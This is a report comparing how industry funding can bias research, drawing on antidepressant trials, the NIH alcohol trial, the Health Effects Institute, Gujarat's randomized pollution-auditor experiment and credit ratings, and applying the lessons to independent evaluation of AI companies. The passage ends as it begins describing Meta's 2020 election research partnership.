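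Selective publication is the best-documented way that company funding skews the evidence about a drug. Companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA to get a new drug approved, so the agency's files include trials that never reached a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared those files with the journals. Of the seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, only the two positive ones were published in journals, while the five negative ones were not. AI companies face the same temptation to withhold unfavorable results when they decide which test results to release.

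When a company publishes a disappointing trial, it can soften the result. Two trials of another antidepressant, desvenlafaxine, failed on the measure chosen in advance. They were published in one combined paper that used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and the combined result was statistically significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the original method and found no significant benefit. The combined paper did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of its results section. Cochrane found signs of such softening across medicine, since conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). An AI company can similarly soften its findings when it condenses a long safety report into a launch announcement.

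### Trial registration

The main remedy for missing trials is registration. Before enrolling patients, researchers list the trial and what they plan to measure in a public database, so that outsiders can notice if the results never appear or the main outcome measure changes. The United States launched its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes editors of leading journals, announced that its members would publish only registered trials. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post results.

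The gap seems to have narrowed. Oostrom estimated a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in those published later. The effect was close to zero among trials registered in advance, but these made up only 12% of her sample and the estimate is imprecise.

Turner and colleagues also found that reporting had improved. Journals accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants, but 47% of those of antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by 0.10 standard deviations and the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

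Neither study can show that registration was the only cause. Lawsuits and bad publicity were also pressuring companies at the time, and the 2007 law came only two years after the journals' rule. Enforcement has also been weak. By 2022 the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines it could have imposed under the law, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues would prefer journals to decide whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. By 2021 more than 300 journals offered this option, but few major medical journals did.

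### Who controls the data

Registration reveals that a trial exists, but it does not give researchers control over the results. In 2001 the journal editors' committee said its members would require authors to disclose the sponsor's role in a study. Many members would also ask the lead author to confirm that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The committee now advises researchers not to sign contracts that let a sponsor restrict their access to the data or their right to publish.

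Journals have often failed to enforce the disclosure part of these rules, according to TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for open trial results. Only 20 of the 95 industry-funded statin trials described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those 20 the sponsor had helped with the study, for example by analysing data or writing the paper.

US rules on financial interests cover researchers more than trials. Since 1999, companies applying for approval of a drug have had to tell the FDA about certain financial interests of the doctors who tested it. Researchers with federal health grants must tell their institutions about financial interests above $5,000 that relate to their work. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the figures. These disclosures can alert readers to a conflict of interest,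 but they would not have revealed the five missing vilazodone trials.

Companies remain closely involved in the most-cited clinical trials. Among 600 such trials published from 2019 to 2022, 68% had industry funding, and company employees helped analyse the data in 47% (Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*). The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded jointly with others, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. The rate may have been lower in jointly funded trials because the other funders restrained the companies, or because those funders preferred to support trials whose outcome was harder to predict.

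## Two joint government and industry programmes: the NIH alcohol trial and the Health Effects Institute

When companies and other funders pay for research together, how they divide control may matter as much as how much each pays. Two American programmes that mixed public and company money had very different results. Alcohol companies agreed to pay most of the cost of a National Institutes of Health (NIH) trial of moderate drinking, but NIH shut it down in June 2018, four months after it enrolled its first participants. Vehicle makers have typically paid half the budget of the Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research body founded in 1980, whose work has strengthened the case for limiting pollution. Both programmes are closer precedents for joint funds such as the British government's Alignment Project than the tobacco industry's research council is.

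### A trial of one drink a day

Light drinkers tend to have less heart disease than people who don't drink, while heavy drinkers have more, so a graph of risk against drinking looks like a J. Researchers disagree about whether alcohol causes the lower risk among light drinkers. Some people give up drinking because they are ill, and a study that counts them as abstainers will make abstaining look unhealthy. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) reports that studies that correct for this find a smaller benefit or none.

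The NIH alcohol trial, also known as MACH15, was the first to test whether moderate drinking affects the risk of developing cardiovascular disease or diabetes by randomly assigning people to drink or abstain. It aimed to enrol about 7,800 people aged 50 or over at high risk of cardiovascular disease. Half would have one drink a day, containing about 15 grams of alcohol, and half would have none, for six years on average (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*).

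The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of NIH, expected to contribute $20 million to the trial over ten years. Private donors had pledged or given another $67.7 million by June 2018, according to an NIH statement reprinted in DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018). They included five of the world's largest alcohol producers: Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. By NIH's figures, private money made up 77% of the $87.7 million total. Press reports usually put the planned cost at $100 million, which would make the private share about two thirds.

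The companies gave the money to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, rather than directly to the scientists. The foundation is a separate body that raises private donations for NIH research and maintains firewalls between donors and researchers. Formally, the trial had both a public partner and an intermediary.

### What happened before the foundation got involved

In March 2018 The New York Times reported that NIAAA officials and scientists had courted alcohol companies to fund the trial. NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered two reviews. NIH's management office looked at whether staff had broken rules, and a working group of the director's advisory committee looked at how staff had planned the trial and whether the science was sound.

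The working group found "early and frequent engagement" between NIAAA staff and industry representatives, many of whom worked for companies that later donated, according to a follow-up report by NIH (2018). NIH forbids its employees to solicit gifts, and the management office concluded that a few had violated its policies in seeking the money. All the violations took place before the foundation became involved. Both reviews cleared the foundation, and NIH found no fault with its agreement for the trial. The firewall worked as designed, but it was set up after the NIAAA staff and industry representatives it should have kept apart had already been talking for months.

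Some of the officials also hid what they were doing from colleagues. In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the foundation was looking for industry money for a large alcohol study. A senior NIAAA staff member who knew nothing about the plan forwarded the article and asked whether something was wrong. Senior leaders agreed not to answer yet, though one wrote that "we can't keep him totally in the dark", according to the working group's report, quoted in MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*.

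NIAAA staff also undermined the competition for the grant. While writing the call for applications, they consulted two or three researchers about its structure and content, and those researchers later led the trial. NIAAA never presented the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other scientists could have learned of it. The working group concluded that staff had effectively steered the money to an investigator they had already chosen.

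### What the companies asked about

NIH published many of the emails with the working group's report, and Mitchell and colleagues analysed the ones that involved industry executives. The trial's researchers made the first approach, to Diageo in 2013. Trade associations and other producers then joined the discussions, and the industry-funded International Center for Alcohol Policies collected the companies' questions. The emails run from June 2013 to February 2015 and refer to conference calls, presentations, drinks and meals.

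Executives asked about nearly every important part of the design, including the number of participants, the choice of countries and how the researchers would communicate any negative results. One asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues do not say whether the researchers adopted this suggestion. Years before any participant began drinking for the trial, one researcher reassured the companies that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

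From the start, the executives also wanted assurance that NIAAA would have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. So NIAAA's $20 million would have been worth more to the companies than the money it saved them, because it also put the government's name on the trial.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced a biased design together. NIAAA officials thought the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so they and the researchers had to persuade large companies that the trial was in their interest. This gave them good reason to offer a favourable design without any company having to demand one. An academic who pitches an expensive safety study to an AI company has a similar incentive to leave out the parts that might worry the company.

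The emails are strong evidence of how the fundraising worked, but weaker evidence of who was responsible for each design choice. Researchers who sincerely expected moderate drinking to be healthy might have designed much the same trial with public money. The trial's researchers have defended the scientific integrity of their decisions.

### The harms it could have missed

NIH asked additional scientists to examine the design, and they found that the trial had too few participants and too little follow-up to show anything meaningful about cancer. Cancers can take many years to become detectable, and even one drink a day raises the risk of breast cancer.

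A rough calculation shows that the trial was unlikely to detect a small increase in breast cancer. Suppose half the participants were women, or about 1,950 in each group, and 2% of the abstaining women developed breast cancer during the trial. If a daily drink raised that risk by a tenth, there would be about 43 cases among the drinkers and 39 among the abstainers. Chance alone could easily produce a gap twice that size. The trial had a much better chance of detecting an effect on heart disease, because it recruited people already at high risk of it.

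The trial also left out women at high risk of breast cancer, according to the NZ Herald. This was a sensible way to protect them, but it would also have reduced the number of cancers in the results. Mitchell and colleagues found that the companies had discussed with the researchers whether to exclude women with a family history of breast cancer and whether to count breast cancer as a secondary outcome.

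The trial's main measure counted several cardiovascular events together but omitted heart failure, which heavy drinking can cause. The working group warned that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

### Why NIH stopped it

Enrolment began on February 5, 2018, and NIH suspended it on May 10, when the trial had 105 participants. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its funding in June, about a week before the working group reported. The advisory committee then recommended ending the trial, and Collins agreed. By then the trial had used $4 million of public money and $11.8 million in private donations.

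NIH stopped the trial because it doubted that anyone could trust the results, whatever they were. More participants and a longer trial might have fixed the flaws in the design, but NIH could not undo the contacts with industry or the unfair competition for the grant. The trial ended before it produced any findings, so nobody can know whether the companies' money would have changed them.

Disclosure had failed too. The foundation's website named the five alcohol companies, but the trial's website did not. The trial's entry in the official registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, listed only NIAAA as sponsor, so a prospective participant who looked it up there would have thought the government was paying for it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the researchers' 2016 article making the case for the trial did not disclose their dealings with the companies.

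NIH then set new rules, several of which cover the period before a donor signs an agreement. Staff who propose a partnership must describe their earlier contacts with possible donors, including how often they met. Outside scientists should not help write calls for applications, and NIH must make the final decisions on trial design and data analysis. NIH also planned to keep a central record of partnerships that any of its institutes had declined for non-scientific reasons, so that a company turned down by one institute could not approach another without the second knowing.

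The question the trial set out to answer is still open. A later review of moderate drinking reached no conclusions with high certainty, and reaching them would probably require a randomized trial (National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*). A Spanish randomized trial called UNATI may now provide that evidence. It is funded by the European Research Council, a public body, and will follow more than 10,000 regular drinkers for four years to compare giving up alcohol with drinking moderately (*A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*). By November 2025 it had recruited more than 7,500 people (*The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease*). A large trial on a closely related question was therefore possible with public money, although NIAAA's officials may have been right that they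 could not pay for their own trial without the alcohol industry.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study urban air pollution, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA regulates vehicle emissions and manufacturers have to pay for the changes it requires, so each had reason to distrust research funded by the other alone and to want a shared source of evidence.

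The institute divides the work as follows:

1. EPA and the vehicle makers each typically provide half of the funding. EPA's share came to $25 million for 2015 to 2020. There were 28 contributing companies in 2000, so no single manufacturer supplied most of the industry's half.
2. An independent board of directors governs the institute. Its members come from science and policy.
3. A research committee prepares a five-year plan, taking suggestions from the sponsors and others. It then selects the studies and oversees them.
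4. A separate review committee, which has no part in choosing or overseeing studies, evaluates the finished work and writes a commentary on it.
5. The institute publishes all the results together with the commentaries (MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*).

Scientists who choose a study may become attached to it and be slow to see its faults. With separate committees, the people who judge the results are not the ones who picked the researchers. Sponsors don't review the reports before publication, so a company cannot use a privacy or confidentiality review to delay an unwelcome finding.

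Sponsors could influence the research mainly through the five-year plan, for which they can suggest topics. Companies could use this to steer the research towards questions that suit them, even if they never influence a result. EPA can suggest topics too, which probably limits the effect, but that would not help with a topic that neither EPA nor the industry wanted to raise.

### Rechecking two air pollution studies

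The institute's best-known test began with two studies that linked air pollution to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study, published in 1995, followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Both found higher death rates in cities with higher levels of fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel.

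In 1997 EPA relied partly on these studies to set new national limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded that outsiders be allowed to check the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society had promised participants confidentiality, so they did not want to release their records publicly. Instead, they asked the Health Effects Institute to organize an independent reanalysis and offered it full access to the records.

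The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute chose the people involved. Its board appointed a nine-member expert panel and considered nobody who had worked on either study. The board did not automatically reject people who had taken a public position on EPA's new limits, and the panel included Suresh Moolgavkar, who had published criticism of this kind of research. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel picked one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa after checking for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as close collaboration with the original researchers, advocacy about the new limits or authorship of EPA's scientific assessment.

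Industry also had input through a nine-member advisory board, which included employees of General Motors and Mobil alongside people from EPA, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association. The board commented on the plan and on early progress, and the institute presented the plan for public comment.

Krewski's team first checked whether the original records were accurate. Auditors drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. They found that a programming error in the Six Cities data had cut short the follow-up of some participants, losing about 1% of the total observation time, with the largest losses in two of the cleaner cities. Errors in the Cancer Society data had left out 5,421 deaths among women. Correcting the mistakes did not materially change the results.

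The auditors could not check the Cancer Society study's pollution measurements because the raw data were unavailable. They built a new pollution dataset from historical records instead and got essentially the same results.

The team then repeated the original calculations:

| Study | Increase in death rate, original | Increase in death rate, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
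| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

Each figure compares the cities with the most and the least fine-particle pollution. The Cancer Society figures cover the 50 cities with data on fine particles.

Matching the original numbers showed only that the researchers had calculated correctly. Critics also argued that the method might be wrong, since people in polluted cities might die earlier for other reasons. The team added information that the original papers had not used, such as physical activity and marital status, and then features of each city, such as income and the number of hospital beds. The link between particles and deaths held in almost all of these tests.

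Some tests did weaken the link between particle pollution and deaths. Nearby cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so the 154 cities provide less independent evidence than 154 unrelated cities would. The link became weaker when the team allowed for this, and also when it accounted for sulfur dioxide, a gas that was itself associated with deaths. In the Six Cities data, allowing for the fall in pollution over the years reduced the link substantially, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, but warned that the adjustment for nearby cities might have gone too far and hidden part of the particles' real effect.

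So a body that got half its money from vehicle makers upheld evidence for rules that could cost them money. Their funding may even have made the result more persuasive, because they would have found it harder to dismiss a reanalysis by a body they helped fund than one by EPA. But this could have been a harder test of the institute's independence. Vehicles are only one source of fine particles, so the findings also threatened power plants and other industries. And the original results were already public, so the institute could not have suppressed them.

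### Other results and criticism

Later work supports this. In 2009 the institute published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants, which confirmed the risks and indicated that deaths from heart disease linked to fine particles might be much higher than previously thought (DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009)). In 2002 researchers found a problem with a statistical model used in most studies of daily pollution and deaths, and the institute then published corrected analyses of a major study it had funded. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) highlighted a study which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced poor birth outcomes.

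These are individual examples, and the institute chose some of them to advertise its work. A better test would compare all its findings with those of similar studies without company funding, as Cochrane did for drug trials.

At Congress's request, the government's audit office examined the institute in 1986, including its internal controls, the credibility of its research and whether it was reducing disputes between EPA and industry (GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986)). The reanalysis did not satisfy everyone. Some critics had argued that all data from federally funded research should be public, but the agreement with Harvard and the Cancer Society gave access to a team that the institute had picked, and barred it from passing the original records to anyone else without the researchers' written consent. That protected the participants, but sceptics had to trust the institute's choice of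 team.

The institute has since taken money from companies outside the vehicle industry. *HEI Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the American Petroleum Institute among the supporters of special projects and other research. Its affiliate HEI Energy studies pollution from oil and gas production with funding from EPA, a foundation and several oil companies, and says it selects and reviews research independently of them. Its recent findings include both good and bad news for those companies. One study indicated that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure, while another found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the sites studied.

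### The public half of the money

In 2025 and 2026 the more obvious threat to the institute came from its public funder. The Trump administration proposed cutting EPA's budget by 54.4% for the 2026 fiscal year, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). The proposal was not final, and in its 2025 annual report the institute thanked sponsors in both government and industry for "their sustained support" and set out a research plan running to 2030.

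Still, if EPA cut its contribution by 54.4% and the vehicle makers kept paying the same amount, their share would rise from 50% to about 69%. If the institute insisted on equal shares instead, it would lose more than half of its core income.

Public funders can also interfere with research for their own reasons. In autumn 2025 EPA cancelled the National Academies' contract for work on how pollution and other stresses combine to affect health. The Academies, which advise the US government on science, had already released the report in draft. EPA gave no public explanation, according to NYU Law (2026).

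### Why the outcomes differed

Industry employees commented on the research design in both programmes, so contact with companies cannot by itself explain why the alcohol trial failed. A more likely explanation is that the alcohol companies were still deciding whether to pay when they asked about age limits and cancer, and could refuse if they disliked the answers. The vehicle makers supported the Health Effects Institute's programme as a whole, similar to the pooled payment of auditors, and an expert panel chose who would do the reanalysis. General Motors could offer advice, but the researchers did not have to please it to get funding.

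This explanation has the best evidence, because NIH traced the rule-breaking to the period when its staff were raising money. NIAAA was due to pay about 23% of the cost of the alcohol trial, compared with EPA's half of the Health Effects Institute's budget. A larger public share might not have helped, because officials willing to hide their fundraising from colleagues could have done the same to raise a smaller sum.

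A government partner also offers little protection against bias if it hopes for the same result as the companies. NIAAA's staff and the alcohol companies both expected the trial to show that moderate drinking was good for the heart. By contrast, EPA had just based a national standard on the two air pollution studies, while much of industry hoped to discredit them, so each side had a reason to watch for bias in the other's favour.

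Openness and competition probably helped too. The institute named its industry advisers in the report and chose from 13 teams, whereas NIAAA's staff concealed their contacts and favoured one investigator. The institute also had a separate committee to criticize the finished work. Outside reviewers found the weaknesses in the alcohol trial, but only after newspaper reports prompted NIH to ask for a review.

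Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The tasks also differed, because Krewski's team worked with participants and deaths that other researchers had already recorded, which left less room to build in a favourable answer. The designers of a new trial can choose whom to enrol, what to count and when to stop, so a funder has far more to gain from influencing them.

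## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In both tobacco research and drug trials, companies chose whom to fund, so some of the difference in results may come from that choice rather than from the money. An experiment can remove this doubt by deciding at random which companies get to choose and pay the people who check them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment of this kind, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It involved factory pollution auditors rather than scientists, but the auditors were in much the same position as many AI evaluators, because the company they were checking had hired them and could replace them.

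### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

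The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

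To find out how much the factories polluted, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements in the same places. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and 7% as above it. The engineers found 19% just below the limit and 59% above it.

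The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If factories had been saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law requires, both sets of readings would have bunched there. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, presumably because auditors saved money by writing down a number slightly under the limit instead of measuring. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

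### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported. The fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
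3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The central pool held money raised for the study, not fees from the factories, so the experiment tested what happens when the audited company stops paying altogether. It did not test a pool that the companies paid into.

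### More honest reports and less pollution

Auditors became much more honest under the new system. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell just below the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more factories just below the limit than the engineers did. But across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5.

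Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest auditors. Barnes and Bero could not make this same-firm comparison for tobacco. A stricter version, which also allowed for each factory's true pollution, found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

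About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

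The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were still over the limit afterwards. These factories had the most to fear from an honest audit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

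The new system did not get more factories to file audits. Under both systems, about 30% filed none in the first year despite the threat of closure, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Random assignment makes it harder for a company to find a friendly auditor, but it doesn't stop a company from refusing to be audited.

### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Their sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even if the auditors were paid a fixed fee from a pool. And without repeat measurements, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the factory.

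Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before anyone had mentioned a bonus, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Their readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped too. The evidence for the bonus's effect is weaker than the main result because every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, and something else that changed that season could have caused the rise.

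Tentative evidence suggests that repeat measurements improve auditors' accuracy even when the company still chooses and pays them. Near the end of the study, engineers began making unannounced checks at some factories under the old system. Auditors whose work they had recently checked became more accurate at other factories under that system. If this finding holds, AI companies that hire their own evaluators could still make the results more trustworthy by letting someone else repeat a random sample of the tests.

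The experiment also lasted only two years. Auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the engineers who checked them, and the effect would then have faded.

### What India did next

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now matches auditors to factories, so neither auditors nor government officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price for each audit. J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, presents the reform as a success for their research. But J-PAL gives no later measurements of the auditors' accuracy, so it is hard to know whether the improvement lasted once factories were paying again.

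India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national audit rules that also require random assignment. They bar auditors from taking gifts from a company they audit, holding a financial interest in it or checking their own earlier work for it. The rules leave the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. They are inconsistent about who chooses the auditor, because another clause lists audits carried out "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

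### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had a similar conflict of interest with far larger consequences. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages to investors paid the agencies to rate those bundles. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank could go to another agency if the first refused to give a bundle the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated bundles lost much of their value when the American housing market collapsed.

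There is some evidence that payment itself affected ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies in 2011. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business to lose. This fits the Gujarat result, although nobody randomly chose which companies would pay.

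Reformers mostly let banks keep choosing and paying the rating agencies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to collect their fees up front. An agency could then keep its fee even if its rating disappointed the bank, but the bank could still choose another agency next time. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate.

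Accounting reform went further, but it also left the choice of auditor to the company. A 2002 law required public companies to pay fees that support a board overseeing their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

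Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for their reputations can help keep a small number of well-known credit rating agencies honest, but they think the financial crisis showed that this is not enough without a regulator. AI evaluation also depends on a few well-known organizations, so relying on their reputations alone would be risky.

### What AI evaluation would need

Several proposals would apply the same idea to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable terms. Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing group AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding, according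 to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts model credits. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. Under their plan, the law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance, and a separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. All four authors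 belong to an organization that promotes independent evaluation, a field that would gain from such a fund, but their plan includes most of what seems to have worked in Gujarat.

Random assignment needs enough competent evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same standard measurements. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and the evaluators they already hire. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that AI auditors lack shared standards and tools. If only three groups can run a difficult test and all of them hope to work for the company later, choosing one at random will do little to make the evaluation independent. An AI evaluator also needs more than a day to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer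 assignments in fields where getting to know the client is expensive.

The repeat measurements worked because there was a right answer to compare with. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law set a limit on emissions. Some AI tests can be checked in nearly the same way, because a second team can run the same questions and compare the scores if the company keeps the tested version of the model available. But whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement, so a second team can only offer another opinion. A bonus for accuracy would reward evaluators for agreeing with that team, even if it was wrong. The regulator in Gujarat had also decided which pollutants to measure. If the company or the fund picks the wrong AI tests, even an honest evaluator chosen at random could miss a serious danger.

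Someone also needs the authority to assign evaluators and get them access to the companies. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that private auditors appointed by a public body may get less access than the body would, and that the appointment process could cause delays. Gujarat's board could close a factory that refused an audit, and its power to punish heavy polluters is the most likely reason more honest reports led to less pollution. No AI regulator in the United States has comparable powers over evaluations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not specify who will approve the auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify evaluation organizations, but no AI company has to use one.

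## Meta's 2020 election research with university scientists

Meta holds the records of what Facebook users see and decides how their feeds work, so outsiders can't check Facebook the way an engineer in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading, by sampling the same chimney. In early 2020, researchers at Meta invited university scientists to help them study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text of the papers, but they depended on the company for the data.

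### Who controlled what

Meta's researchers approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led the academic side and chose 15 more academics. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Stroud and Tucker already had ties to Meta and could pick only people who had taken part in Social Science One, the company's earlier data-sharing programme.

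Meta paid for the study but did not pay the academics. Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from Facebook "was crucial to our independence". But this decision limited the academics' access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. In this project, only Meta's staff could handle individual users' records. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

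The other rules favoured the academics, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academics proposed the questions and study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block a result. An academic led each paper and had the final say over its text. The team preregistered its studies by filing its hypotheses and planned analyses before it had the data. Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to learn the results until a few weeks before publication.

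The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He watched the project almost from the start, whereas NIH learned what had gone wrong in its alcohol trial from a newspaper. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews.

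### Three months without the algorithm

The first four papers came out in Science and Nature on July 27, 2023. The one that later caused the most argument tested a popular proposal to make social media less divisive by showing people the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm rank them. Andrew Guess of Princeton led the study with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford.

Meta recruited adults in the United States through survey invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. Volunteers agreed to share their activity on the platforms, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the November 3 election, the researchers randomly gave some of them a chronological feed and left the others with the normal algorithmic one.

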